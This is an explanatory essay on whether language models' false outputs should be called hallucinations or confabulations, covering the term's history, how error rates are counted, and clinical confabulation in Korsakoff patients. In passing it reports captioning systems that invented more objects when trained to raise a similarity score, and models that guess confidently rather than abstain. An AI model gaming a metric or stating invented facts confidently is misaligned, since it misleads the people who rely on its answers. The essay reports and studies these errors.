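# "Hallucination" or "confabulation": what to call the false outputs of language models, and whether they are becoming rarer

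## What a false output is, what it has been called, and how it is counted

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes state falsehoods in fluent, confident prose. Most people call such a statement a "hallucination". Some clinicians, AI researchers and official bodies prefer "confabulation", the term for false memories that people produce without meaning to deceive. A neutral name is "false output", meaning a statement by a model that is untrue or that the model's source does not support. People also disagree about whether newer models produce fewer false outputs, partly because they count them in different ways.

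An invented reference is the standard example of a false output. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes asking three popular chatbots, including ChatGPT, for the title of computer scientist Adam Kalai's 2001 doctoral dissertation. None gave the right title or year. Errors like this are hard to catch because a made-up title reads just like a real one, and only someone who looks it up will find out.

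### Where the text comes from

A language model predicts the next piece of a text. The process is easiest to follow in the small models that Karpathy (2015) built for a blog post, which predicted one character at a time. The network reads some text and gives a probability to every character that could come next. During training, a program compares those probabilities with the character that actually came next and adjusts the network slightly to give that character a higher probability. It repeats this through the whole text, many times. To write something new, the program draws a character according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and feeds the longer text back in to get the next character. Today's models are vastly larger and work with pieces of words, but they generate text in the same way.

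The draw involves chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At a very low temperature, the network that Karpathy had trained on one investor's essays kept repeating the phrase "all the same thing that was a startup". Higher temperatures gave more variety and more mistakes. Because of the draw, a model can also give different answers to the same question.

Karpathy trained another network on 96 megabytes of Wikipedia. It learned to write passable article markup, with the brackets closed correctly. In one sample it cited a Yahoo web address that does not exist, and Karpathy wrote that "the model just hallucinated it". The network also made up timestamps and identification numbers. Training had rewarded it for text that resembles Wikipedia, and a plausible address does, whether or not the page exists.

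In this first stage, called pretraining, chatbot developers train a model to predict an enormous body of text. The model gains its knowledge during pretraining, because learning that Paris is in France helps it predict sentences about Paris. In the second stage, post-training, developers train the model further on sample answers and on judgments of which answers are better. Post-training shapes the tone and length of the model's answers, what it refuses, and whether it ever says "I don't know". An answer of "I don't know", or a refusal to answer, is called an abstention. A chatbot asked about a dissertation can be right, be wrong or abstain, and much of the argument over whether models are improving is about how to treat abstentions.

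### From fingerprints and faces to errors

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception, such as a voice, without an outside stimulus. A confabulation is a false or distorted memory or explanation that a person offers without intending to deceive. Some clinicians object to calling false outputs "hallucinations", partly because perception and memory are different faculties. In computing, "hallucination" first referred to something that engineers wanted their programs to do.

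The word "hallucination" was in use by 1986, when it appeared in a doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology. In *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*, Mjolsness (1986) set out to remove noise from fingerprints, such as holes left by sweat pores and false bridges between ridges. Mjolsness planned to build a network that would turn random input into clean, fingerprint-like stripes, a process the thesis called "hallucination", and then modify it to turn a noisy real print into a similar but clean one. The modification worked only for idealized one-dimensional slices of a print.

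A better-known use came fourteen years later in Baker and Kanade's *Hallucinating Faces* (2000), which aimed to enlarge the tiny faces in surveillance footage. Ordinary interpolation smooths between existing pixels and adds no detail. Baker and Kanade's program drew on a collection of 596 photographs of faces. For each point in the small picture, it found the training face that matched best there and copied that face's fine detail. It then solved for the large picture that best fitted both the copied detail and the small original. It could enlarge a face from 12 by 16 pixels to 96 by 128, or 64 times as many pixels. They wrote that "the additional pixels are, in effect, hallucinated," and meant this as a selling point.

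In tests of fourfold enlargement, Baker and Kanade's program almost never did worse than standard interpolation once it had about 5,000 training samples. It did do worse on a set of miscellaneous pictures, mostly outdoor scenes, where the details of faces were no help. Baker and Kanade pointed out that the enlargement adds no new information, but they expected that people who saw the enlarged face would be "much more confident" about whether they had met its owner. Plausible detail that comes from the training data rather than the input, and makes people more confident, is useful in a sharpened photograph, but people later complained about it in chatbots.

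Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, credit Baker and Kanade with the first use of the word in computer vision, but it had appeared earlier in work on fingerprints. They are right that its early sense was positive. The word took on a negative sense in the late 2010s, in several fields at about the same time.

In machine translation, neural networks were then replacing an older statistical method that pieced sentences together from stored phrases. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained both kinds of system on one type of German and English text and tested them on another. One test sentence, from film subtitles, meant "Look around you." The neural system trained on translations of the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls", and the one trained on software documentation produced "Switches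 to paused." The older method also failed, but its output was obviously wrong. When trained on medical texts, it produced "Schaue by dich around". Koehn and Knowles worried that "hallucinated content" would mislead people who use translation to get the gist of a foreign text. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, adopted the word as a technical term for translations "completely untethered from the source material".

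The clearest case came from image captioning, where a system described a woman on the phone as "sitting on a bench" although the photograph showed no bench. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) compared a range of systems and found that those which invented more objects tended to make the mistakes that a predictor of text alone would make. For instance, one system added a fork when captioning a picture of a plate of broccoli. The field's usual metrics did little to discourage such inventions. CIDEr, which scores a caption by its similarity to captions people have written, gave the caption with the bench 0.87 and a correct caption without it 0.54. When developers trained systems directly to raise their CIDEr scores, the systems often invented more objects. In one system, the share of captions with an invented object rose from 8.4% to 13.6%.

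So the word had changed in connotation but kept much of its meaning. In both 2000 and 2018, it referred to detail that came from what the system had learned and had no basis in its input.

### Contradicting the source, or going beyond it

A system that summarizes a document can garble the document's content or add something that isn't in it. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) called a garbling an intrinsic hallucination and an addition an extrinsic one. Their example is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just become the Conservative candidate for mayor of London, with Labour's Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival. One system wrote of "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". Every element of that phrase is in the article, but the combination is wrong, so the error is intrinsic. Another system called the candidate Nigel Goldsmith.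 The name Nigel does not appear in the article, so the error is extrinsic.

A third system placed the election in 2016. The article does not mention the year, so this too is an extrinsic hallucination by the definition, although 2016 is correct. The BBC journalist who wrote the original one-sentence summary also included the year.

Maynez and colleagues asked trained annotators to check summaries of 500 articles, with three people judging each summary. More than 70% of the one-sentence summaries contained an intrinsic or extrinsic hallucination. Most were extrinsic, and over 90% of these additions were wrong. The researchers thought a summary could go beyond its document as long as what it added was true, but they noted that the field had not agreed on this.

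The survey by Ji and colleagues applied the split to translation, dialogue and other tasks, and drew the boundary a little differently. In the survey, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when a source dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary dates it to 2021. An extrinsic hallucination is a statement that the source can neither confirm nor refute. The survey also distinguishes faithfulness, which is agreement with the source, from factuality, which is agreement with the world. It defines hallucination by faithfulness, so, oddly, an output can be a hallucination without being false. If a model recites a real person's phone number from its training data, the output is a serious fault but hardly false, and it still counts as a hallucination because the number is not in the source.

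Conversely, an output can be false even when its source supports it. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, describes how Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary in its search results, cited an April Fools' story about microscopic bees powering computers and presented it as fact.

The examples of the correct year and the bees show why a single score for "hallucination" can mislead. Grounded tests give a model documents and check whether it keeps to them. Recall tests give it only the question, so that it must answer from its training, and check the answer against the facts. A model would do well on a grounded test if it faithfully summarized a hoax, but could lose points for adding a correct year that the article leaves out. Ji and colleagues observed that researchers were already treating world knowledge as the source for questions with no document attached. In that case,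 "unfaithful" and "untrue" mean the same thing, and "hallucination" means roughly what the public now means by it.

The term "hallucination" reached the public with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on November 30, 2022. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched fourteen research databases for the years 2013 to October 2023, reviewed about 3,750 records and found 333 that defined the term for language models. Hardly any definitions from outside computer science were older than ChatGPT, but after its release medicine, law and other fields each wrote their own. By the end of 2023, "hallucinate" had been named a word of the year, and Dictionary.com had recorded a 46% rise in searches for it.

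The 333 definitions differ, and some contradict each other. Even within machine translation, one group of researchers defined hallucination as fluent but irrelevant output, another as fluent but inadequate output, and a third as abnormal output unrelated to the source. Later definitions tend to emphasize plausibility. Shao's is typical, describing output that seems plausible but contains fabricated or inaccurate information. Maleki and colleagues also collected alternative names, including delusion, fabrication, stochastic parroting, hasty generalization, factual errors and "mistakes", but a change of name would not by itself have settled which outputs to count. They found confabulation in two papers, one of which did not define it.

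### Three denominators

Even if a false output is defined as a wrong answer to a factual question, the rate still depends on what the number of wrong answers is divided by. Here are two invented models, each given the same 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 75 |
| Wrong | 30 | 20 |
| Abstained | 30 | 5 |
| Wrong ÷ all questions | 30% | 20% |
| Wrong ÷ questions attempted | 43% (30 of 70) | 21% (20 of 95) |
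| Wrong ÷ responses that were not correct | 50% (30 of 60) | 80% (20 of 25) |

Dividing the number of false answers by all questions gives the false-answer share. This matters to someone who asks a chatbot 100 questions and reads every reply, because they would get 30 false answers from A and 20 from B. Dividing by only the questions attempted leaves out the abstentions. This second rate is also lower for B, and it suits a reader who already has an answer and wants to know how far to trust it.

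Dividing wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, including abstentions, reverses the models' order. AA-Omniscience, a recall test, publishes this figure as its "hallucination rate". Model A failed to get 60 questions right and abstained on half of them, so its rate is 50%. Model B failed on only 25 but guessed at 20 of them, so its rate is 80%. B got many more questions right than A, but it was much less likely to abstain on the ones it couldn't get right.

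A short formula connects the two figures that disagree:

false-answer share = hallucination rate × share of questions not answered correctly

The share of false answers is 50% of 60%, or 30%, for A and 80% of 25%, or 20%, for B. A model can therefore lower this share by learning more facts or by guessing less, but learning more facts does not directly lower its hallucination rate and can even raise it. If B's developers teach it the five facts on which it abstained, it will have 80 right answers, 20 wrong ones and no abstentions. B will then be more useful and give no more false answers than before, but its hallucination rate will have risen from 80% to 100%.

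The other measures can also mislead. A model that replied "I don't know" to all 100 questions would have a false-answer share and a hallucination rate of zero, but it would be useless. A model that attempted only one easy question and got it right would have no errors among its attempts. None of the three figures means much without the number of right answers.

Longer outputs, such as captions and summaries, can make several claims at once, so anyone counting errors must also decide what counts as one item. Rohrbach and colleagues counted in two ways, as the share of all mentioned objects that were invented and as the share of sentences with at least one invented object. The caption with the bench mentions three objects, a woman, a phone and a bench, so it scores 33% by objects and 100% by sentences. Over a whole test set, their worst system invented 12.6% of the objects it mentioned and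 put an invented object into 17.7% of its captions. The figures also depended on the choice of pictures. For the same design, the share of captions with an invented object rose from 8.4% to 11.3% when the test photographs showed pairs of objects that had not occurred together in training.

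## The arguments for and against each word

Most of the published objections to "hallucination" date from 2023 and 2024, soon after ChatGPT made the word common. Many came from psychiatrists and psychologists, who already used it for something else. People tend to conflate three complaints: that a language model perceives nothing, that the word harms patients, and that it makes the software's normal operation look like a rare fault. Only the complaint about perception clearly favors "confabulation".

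### A model perceives nothing

Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, a short article by a psychiatrist and two public-health researchers, make an argument that fits in three lines:

1. A hallucination is a sensory experience with no outside stimulus.
2. A language model has no sensory experiences.
3. Therefore a language model's false output is not a hallucination.

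They write that the model is instead "making things up". The psychologist Benning (2023), in *"Confabulating" instead of "hallucinating"*, adds that none of these errors comes from misperceiving the user's prompt.

Benning's addition is too strong. Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024), in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, asked ChatGPT for two times the derivative of 3x². The derivative is 6x, so the right answer is 12x, but ChatGPT answered 12. They think it took "two times" as an instruction to find the second derivative. That looks more like a misreading of the question than a gap in memory.

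The three-line argument is valid, but its conclusion is about the literal sense of the word, and people who say that chatbots hallucinate are speaking loosely. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, accept this and argue that the word fails even as a metaphor. The two philosophers rely on a theory by George Lakoff and Mark Johnson, in which a metaphor uses what we know about a familiar thing to help us understand a less familiar one. They think a metaphor can fail because the two things are too different, because nobody can work out which part of one corresponds to which part of the other, or because the supposedly familiar thing is itself unclear. In their view "hallucination" fails in all three ways, because chatbots have no conscious experience, hallucinating happens during perception whereas producing language is a kind of action, and researchers disagree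 about what human hallucinations include and what causes them.

The demand for clarity seems too strict. Pantsar and Fabry give "life is hell" as an example of a failed metaphor because religions describe hell so differently, yet most people who hear it know what the speaker means. Their point about perception and action is better, though how well it works depends on the system, since some systems have an input that they can get wrong. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition program, sometimes inserts words that nobody spoke. It does this more often when the recording is silent or the speech unclear, much as people who hear voices are more likely than others to find words in ambiguous sounds. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, therefore find "hallucination" more fitting for speech recognition and "confabulation" better for chatbots that work only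 with text. They stress, however, that Whisper hears nothing and only calculates which words are likely.

By the same reasoning, "hallucination" suits the captioning system that added a bench to a photograph better than it suits a chatbot that answers from its training. The perception argument therefore supports using different words for different tasks. That would be awkward, because many current models accept pictures, sound and text, and would need both words.

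### Patients and stigma

The psychiatrist Søren Østergaard and the humanities researcher Kristoffer Nielbo published an early version of the stigma argument in the journal *Schizophrenia Bulletin* in 2023. As Maleki and colleagues summarize it, the argument is that "hallucination" names a symptom of mental illness, particularly schizophrenia, and that using the word for software failures ties the symptom to something bad, which could undo some of psychiatry's work against stigma. Østergaard and Nielbo therefore conclude that people who write about AI should use another word.

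Joseph Thornton, a psychiatrist at the University of Florida, made a similar case that August in a letter to *JAMA Internal Medicine*, responding to an article on AI in medicine in which the internist Teva Brender had used the word "hallucinations". Thornton also said that "confabulation" would spare AI further stigma, which is harder to understand because software has no social standing to lose. According to the radiology news site AuntMinnie, Brender replied that using "hallucinations" in this way is stigmatizing and "should be abandoned".

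"Hallucination" does name a symptom, although people with no disorder also have hallucinations, for example after a bereavement. The weak step in the argument is the prediction about attitudes toward patients. People who read every week about hallucinating chatbots may come to think worse of patients who hear voices, but they might equally treat the word as computer jargon and make no connection. Only measurements of readers' attitudes could settle this, and the argument's proponents rely on plausibility instead.

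Even if the harm is real, "confabulation" is a strange remedy, because it is a clinical term too. Smith and colleagues, who recommend the word, say that confabulation occurs in dementia, Wernicke-Korsakoff syndrome (a brain disorder often linked to heavy drinking), brain injury, stroke and schizophrenia. Switching to it would therefore extend the association to other patients without sparing people with schizophrenia. Maleki and colleagues also noticed that "confabulation" and "delusion" raise the same problem.

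*Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2024) reports that the word's supporters consider it more neutral and more considerate toward people with mental disorders. It may well be more neutral now, but probably because few people have heard it. If it replaced "hallucination" in headlines about chatbot errors, it would pick up the same associations.

The stigma argument supports using nonclinical terms, and some of its proponents chose such terms. Østergaard and Nielbo asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for advice on alternatives. According to Center for Humanities Computing's *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin*, a summary from Nielbo's own institute, they settled on labels such as "non sequitur" and "hasty generalization". These labels are precise for faulty reasoning, but they don't fit a case where a chatbot invents the title of a dissertation. Juliani, in *Large Language Models Don't "Hallucinate"*,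 considers "confabulation" an improvement on "hallucination" but thinks the plainer "making things up" describes what happens just as well.

### A rare fault, or the ordinary process

The philosophers Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater object to "hallucination" because it suggests a system that normally registers the facts and occasionally gets them wrong. Their example is Macbeth, who sees a dagger that isn't there but whose eyes are otherwise reliable. A language model produces true and false sentences in the same way, by predicting likely text. The word therefore misleads people about how false outputs arise, and perhaps about how often to expect them.

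The description of the process is right. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guide to the risks of generative AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls false outputs "a natural result of the way generative models are designed". Pantsar and Fabry make the same point by contrasting false outputs with software bugs. A bug makes a program run in a way its programmers didn't intend, but a chatbot can run as intended and still give a wrong date.

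The word "hallucination" may not hide the fact that one process produces both true and false answers, because many people in computing already use the word for that ordinary process. Baker and Kanade used it for what their program was built to do. HITRUST, an organization that publishes security standards, describes hallucination as "often a feature—not a bug" of systems that involve chance. The existence of a single process also doesn't determine how often false outputs occur. Such a process could be wrong half the time or once in a thousand answers, so the rate has to be measured.

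Some critics suspect a commercial motive for using "hallucination". The computer scientist Mary Shaw, quoted in the Wikipedia article *Hallucination (artificial intelligence)*, complains that the word "spins actual errors as somehow being idiosyncratic quirks". *Worth Reading* (2026), a post on the networking blog ipSpace, calls it "a marketing masterstroke" because nobody is quite responsible for a hallucination. Pantsar and Fabry also suspect an economic incentive. They point out that OpenAI conceded, in a footnote to its technical report on GPT-4, its leading model in 2023, that the word could mislead people about the model, but kept using it.

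Researchers in translation and image captioning were already using "hallucination" for errors in 2018, years before there was a chatbot market. Companies therefore didn't invent the term to avoid blame, though they may have had reasons to keep it. "Confabulation" would serve an evasive company just as well, since a patient who confabulates is even less to blame than one who hallucinates.

### What "confabulation" gets right

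The argument for "confabulation" is that it describes what happens. A person who confabulates often fills a gap in memory, and a chatbot with no record of a fact often fills the gap with fluent, plausible text. Neither is trying to deceive anyone. In 2023 the technology journalist Benj Edwards called "confabulation" an imperfect metaphor but a better one than "hallucination", because "there's a creative gap-filling principle at work". Thornton treated a citation of a nonexistent reference as the standard example.

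Benning adds that a request for specific information can provoke a confabulation, as a prompt does with a chatbot. Benning also distinguishes confabulation from amnesia, in which a person loses a memory but doesn't try to fill the gap. By that analogy, amnesia corresponds to an abstention and confabulation to a wrong guess, a contrast that the word "hallucination" doesn't offer.

The phrase "without intent to deceive" gives little reason to prefer "confabulation", because it applies to anything that has no intentions, such as a broken thermometer that gives false readings. The argument for the word is that language models fill gaps in their information with plausible content.

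Smith and colleagues extend the analogy to the anatomy of the brain. They write that confabulation often accompanies damage to the right hemisphere, which leaves a more literal and overconfident left hemisphere unchecked. They compare language models to the left hemisphere, and the people who review a model's medical advice to the right. But the recommendation that people check a chatbot's medical advice follows from the fact that the advice is sometimes wrong, and doesn't depend on the comparison with the brain.

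De Boer and colleagues more cautiously limit the likeness to observable behavior, namely filling gaps and tending toward a coherent story. They say that the underlying mechanisms are "fundamentally different". Although they support the word, they apply it to only some false outputs. If a model repeats a falsehood from its training data, they consider the model misinformed and don't call the output a confabulation.

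### Memory, sincerity and an unfamiliar word

Brender accepted Thornton's criticism of "hallucination" but not the replacement, "confabulation". Brender argued that saying something speaks without intent to deceive treats it as the kind of thing that could have intentions, which raises "the troublesome question of sentience". When Berberette and colleagues adapted "confabulation" to language models, they went beyond denying an intention and attributed one, defining the term as a confident but misleading output "generated with the intention of accurately fulfilling the user's prompt".

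Patients who confabulate typically believe what they say and may defend it against objections. Smith and colleagues list not implying consciousness as an advantage of "confabulation", but they also describe confabulated details as incorrect ones that "are not recognized as such". If the word's meaning includes failing to recognize an error, it suggests someone who could have recognized it.

One objection to "confabulation" is that it means a failure of memory, and a chatbot has no past to remember. Pantsar and Fabry develop this objection with a definition from the philosophy of memory, in which a person confabulates when they seem to remember an event from their own life that never happened, or that resembles a real event only by coincidence. The objection is sound for that definition, but people also misremember facts, and a wrong date for a battle is much closer to what a chatbot produces.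 Pantsar and Fabry's broader complaint is that specialists use "confabulation" in several senses and haven't agreed on a definition. They are right, but specialists haven't agreed on a definition of "hallucination" either.

Researchers who use psychological terms can also classify the same error differently. Berberette and colleagues asked Llama 2, a model from Meta, to describe animals that feed on dead matter and then to cite a source. It cited an article that doesn't exist. They class this as "source amnesia", the inability to remember where one learned something, and keep "confabulation" as a separate category. Thornton considered an invented reference a prime example of confabulation.

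AI researchers have given "confabulation" two nearly opposite technical meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar and colleagues, 2024) uses it for wrong answers that change arbitrarily when someone repeats the question, while *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for errors that persist however the question is worded.

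The most practical objection to "confabulation" is that it is less widely understood than "hallucination" and less evocative, as Smith and colleagues admit. A warning works poorly if readers have to look it up, and Brender asked for a vocabulary that would describe the technology accurately "while remaining accessible to those without AI expertise".

### Keeping the old word

Defenders of "hallucination" argue that a technical term means what its users now mean by it, whatever it meant before. AI took "neuron" from biology without misleading people into thinking that language models contain living cells, and brain scientists took "circuit" and "coding" from computing. If AI researchers and the public already understand "hallucination", replacing it would cut readers off from years of literature and gain little.

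"Hallucination" was established early. By early 2022, Ji and colleagues had surveyed a large literature on the subject, including work on dialogue systems. This casts doubt on a claim, repeated by AuntMinnie, that a *New York Times* reporter was responsible for applying the word to chatbots in February 2023. According to Maleki and colleagues, Ji and colleagues justified the word by comparing fluent false text to a hallucination, which is unreal but feels real. Kim and colleagues keep "hallucination" as the general term because they think "confabulation", in its clinical sense, fits only the errors that come from missing or inaccessible knowledge. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) also keeps the word but gives it a new definition.

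The comparison with "neuron" isn't perfect, because people talk with chatbots, unlike artificial neurons, and can easily come to believe that a chatbot has a mind. Pantsar and Fabry worry that some of these people won't take "ChatGPT hallucinates" as a metaphor.

The greater difficulty is the claim that the word has a settled meaning. The 333 definitions that Maleki and colleagues collected in 2023 already counted against it, and later audits agree. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers about text with "hallucination" in the title, published at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. They sorted the papers by what each one counted as a hallucination:

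| Definition | Share of the 91 papers |
|---|---|
| Any factual error, whether or not the model sounds confident | 40% |
| A confident or plausible error | 35% |
| Output that is unfaithful to a given source | 21% |
| Output that contradicts itself | 4% |

If a model says "I'm not sure, but perhaps 1912" and the right year is 1914, a researcher using the most common definition would count a hallucination, but one whose definition requires confidence would not. Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers. Twenty-three said hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only four said they did so in their own work. The survey is small, and Kim and colleagues were arguing for this distinction, but they collected the answers before showing anyone their proposal.

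Venkit and colleagues reached a similar result in a 2024 audit of research on language. Kim and colleagues cite the audit as finding that the share of papers that define the term has fallen steadily since 2021. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, by Schmidtova, Calò and colleagues, examined 64 studies from 2019 to 2024 in which people judged a system's output for hallucinations, and found that definitions, terms and methods varied substantially. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*, a report from early 2026, notes that medical imaging still has no universally accepted definition.

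Defenders of the word are right that a word can outgrow its origin, but wrong if they claim that this one now has a settled meaning, and a new name wouldn't settle the meaning either.

### "Bullshit", "fabrication" and "guess"

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that a liar cares what the truth is, in order to hide it, while a bullshitter says whatever suits the purpose without caring whether it is true. Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu applied this idea to ChatGPT in the magazine Undark (2023). They thought "confabulation" was the best of the psychiatric terms but preferred "bullshit".

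Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) distinguish soft from hard bullshit. Both are talk that shows no concern for truth, but only hard bullshit includes an attempt to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. They conclude that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit even if it has no intentions, because its sentences look like statements of fact but come from a process that isn't directed at truth. They think there is also a case for calling its output hard bullshit. We often predict what a machine will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims, and ChatGPT behaves as if it aimed to pass for a being that has them.

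Pantsar and Fabry reply that hard bullshit requires a real intention, and that treating a program as if it had one doesn't give it one. If the intention belongs to OpenAI's staff, the claim is about the chatbot's makers rather than the chatbot, and there is no evidence that the staff set out to deceive anyone in this way. This argument seems right. Pantsar and Fabry also object that the definition of soft bullshit presupposes a speaker with an agenda, which a chatbot lacks. This objection is weaker, because Hicks and colleagues could drop the mention of an agenda from their definition and keep the indifference to truth.

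But indifference to truth describes pretraining better than it describes a finished chatbot, because developers also reward accurate answers during post-training, though imperfectly. And "bullshit" can't replace "hallucination" in a count of errors, because it also applies to true statements. *Scholars* (Dolan, 2024), a news report on the paper, quotes Hicks and colleagues as saying that ChatGPT is "bullshitting, even when it's right". By that standard, every answer from every model is bullshit, however few mistakes the model makes. Calling the answers bullshit is a claim about how chatbots work, and false outputs would still need a name of their own.

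"Fabrication" is less prominent, but about 40% of the researchers surveyed by Venkit and colleagues preferred it, according to Kim and colleagues. The psychiatrist Emsley (2023) used it in the title of a short article on ChatGPT, describing the program's errors as "fabrications and falsifications". Both words are also standard terms for research misconduct: fabrication is making up data, and falsification is altering it. Readers can understand them without medical knowledge, and they fit an invented reference well. But they sound like accusations, and a fabricator normally knows what is true or at least knows that the story is made up. NIST reports complaints that "fabrication" humanizes the software as "hallucination" does.

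"Guess" is the mildest candidate. In a 2026 post called "Shameless guesses, not hallucinations", the blogger Scott Alexander argued that training rewards a model for right answers and doesn't penalize wrong ones, so the model answers whether or not it has the information. Students do the same on an exam with no deduction for mistakes. The word is plain, has no clinical history and makes clear that the model could abstain instead.

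The word needs some care as a description of training. Pretraining does penalize poor predictions, but later stages often penalize a wrong answer no more than "I don't know". The word also fits some errors better than others. A model isn't guessing in any ordinary sense when it repeats a common misconception from its training data or garbles a document it has been given.

Each word makes some causes easier to think of than others, and therefore some remedies:

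| Word | Cause it suggests | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The system misreads its input or sees what isn't there | Clearer prompts and better input |
| Confabulation | The system lacks the information and fills the gap | Supply the information, or teach the model to abstain |
| Bullshit | Training aims at plausible text, and truth is incidental | Train for truth, and check even the answers that look right |
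| Fabrication | Someone or something made the claim up | Verify sources and hold someone responsible |
| Guess | Scoring favors an answer over an abstention | Penalize wrong answers more than abstentions |

Nobody has to follow these associations. A developer who says "hallucination" can still penalize wrong answers. But the evidence is against all false outputs having the same cause, so probably no single row of the table is right for all of them. Kim and colleagues retested, on two models, 14 methods for detecting or reducing errors. The methods for reducing errors worked far better on mistakes that some rewording of the question could correct than on mistakes that persisted under every rewording. In the first case the model could produce the right answer but failed to, while in the second it probably had no usable knowledge of it. If a word suggests one cause for both, people who rely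 on it will sometimes choose the wrong remedy.

### What people call it now

The most prominent official user of "confabulation" is NIST, whose July 2024 guide, NIST AI 600-1, lists it among twelve risks of generative AI. NIST defines it as "the production of confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users, and includes output that departs from the prompt or contradicts what the system said earlier. This definition is much broader than filling gaps in memory. It covers, for example, a summary that swaps two names in a patient's record, even though the model was given the correct names.

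NIST explains its choice of "confabulation" in a footnote. It reports that, according to some commenters, "hallucination" and "fabrication" anthropomorphize generative AI. It calls this a risk in itself, because it can wrongly attribute human characteristics to things that are not human. NIST doesn't explain in the footnote why "confabulation", a term for human memory disorders, would avoid this problem. It treats all three words as names for the same thing and calls "hallucination" and "fabrication" colloquial.

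HITRUST followed NIST in choosing "confabulation" but gave the word a different meaning. It says it deliberately focuses on confabulation, which it describes as almost always unwanted, and leaves aside hallucination, which it describes as often useful. It cites NIST's footnote in support, but the footnote is about humanizing software, and NIST doesn't distinguish the two words this way.

Elsewhere "hallucination" remains the usual word. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review from November 2026, uses it for invented citations, unsupported diagnoses and wrong information about medicines, more than three years after doctors began asking their colleagues to stop using the word. Journalists mostly use it too. In May 2026, Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* referred to hallucinations throughout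 and to "confabulated" quotes once, apparently as a synonym. The article also mentions that Edwards, who had argued for "confabulation" in 2023, lost a reporting job in 2026 for publishing what Axios called "AI-hallucinated" quotes.

"Confabulation" has users outside government. De Boer and colleagues chose it for chatbots in June 2026, and a month later *A Taxonomy of Confabulations and the Perception-Reality Gap* (2026) used it as the main term in a study of people who edit virtual scenes with a language model. These individual cases don't show which way usage is moving, and the audits can't either. Kim and colleagues selected papers with "hallucination" in the title, so they would have missed any author who had stopped using the word.

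### Whether the word affects readers

Both sides assume that the choice of word changes what people believe about chatbots or patients. No experiment appears to test this by varying the word alone, though several come close. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) compares experiments in which researchers gave people different cues about an AI system's errors and recorded how sceptical they were, whether they checked the answers, and how much they relied on them. In one, participants read descriptions of the kinds of cases in which the system tends to fail. In another, an AI-generated fictional customer made up an answer to a question that the data couldn't answer, and the researchers recorded whether people adopted it. These cues gave people information about the errors, which a change of name does not.

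Other studies examine how false outputs affect trust. In the virtual scenes, users rated their trust in the system at 3.67 on average when working on a city, where confabulations were most common, and 5.62 when decorating a loft. The city was also the harder task, so the errors may not account for the whole difference. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked users how such experiences had affected their trust. Of these, 49% said it had not changed, 20% reported a slight loss and 31% a significant one. Some of those who lost trust first learned of the problem from an example in the survey.

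That reaction was to a concrete false answer, and a label might have a much smaller effect or none. Testing this would be fairly cheap. Researchers could show everyone the same chatbot answers with the same warning, changing only whether it mentions hallucinations, confabulations, guesses or errors, and count how many people check the answers. The same participants could then answer a standard questionnaire about attitudes to people with psychosis, which would also test the stigma argument.

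## Confabulation in patients and in ordinary memory

There is stronger evidence that patients who confabulate are sincere than that they are filling gaps in memory. In one experiment, several patients who confabulated said they didn't know the answers to questions about things that don't exist. People with healthy brains also have false memories and give false explanations of their own choices.

### Korsakoff's syndrome

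The Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described the classic cases in the late 1880s. The syndrome named after him results from a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), usually after years of heavy drinking. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (Kopelman, 2023) defines it as a loss of memory and learning out of all proportion to any other mental loss, in a patient who is otherwise alert. One of Kopelman's patients, a schoolteacher, had an IQ of 129 and a memory score of 69, on scales where 100 is average.

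Another patient, C, was a 61-year-old man who drank a bottle of whisky a day. In the early 2000s he gave the year as 1976 and his age as 42. After about ten weeks in a hospital in central London, he said he had been there for two days and was near the Essex coast. He said his brother had emigrated, although his brother was visiting every week. He also said he had worked as an aircraft technician the year before, which would have been true 30 years earlier.

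Much of what C said had been true in an earlier decade. In an interview about his life, he scored 21 out of 21 for facts about his childhood and zero for recent facts. On a set of questions designed to elicit confabulation, he confabulated 11 times about events in his life, 9 times about where he was and what the date was, and 7 times about personal facts. Two healthy people of his age did not confabulate in these categories, but on general knowledge they averaged 5 confabulations and C gave only 2. The comparison group was tiny, but in this test C confabulated more than they did only about his own life and situation. *Confabulations in alcoholic Korsakoff patients*, a study of 42 people with the syndrome, also found that they confabulated more than healthy people, and most of all about personal events.

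The vivid stories usually fade over nine months to three years. Occasional false answers can last much longer, and Kopelman found them in half of a group of Korsakoff patients.

### Wrong answers and stories that patients act on

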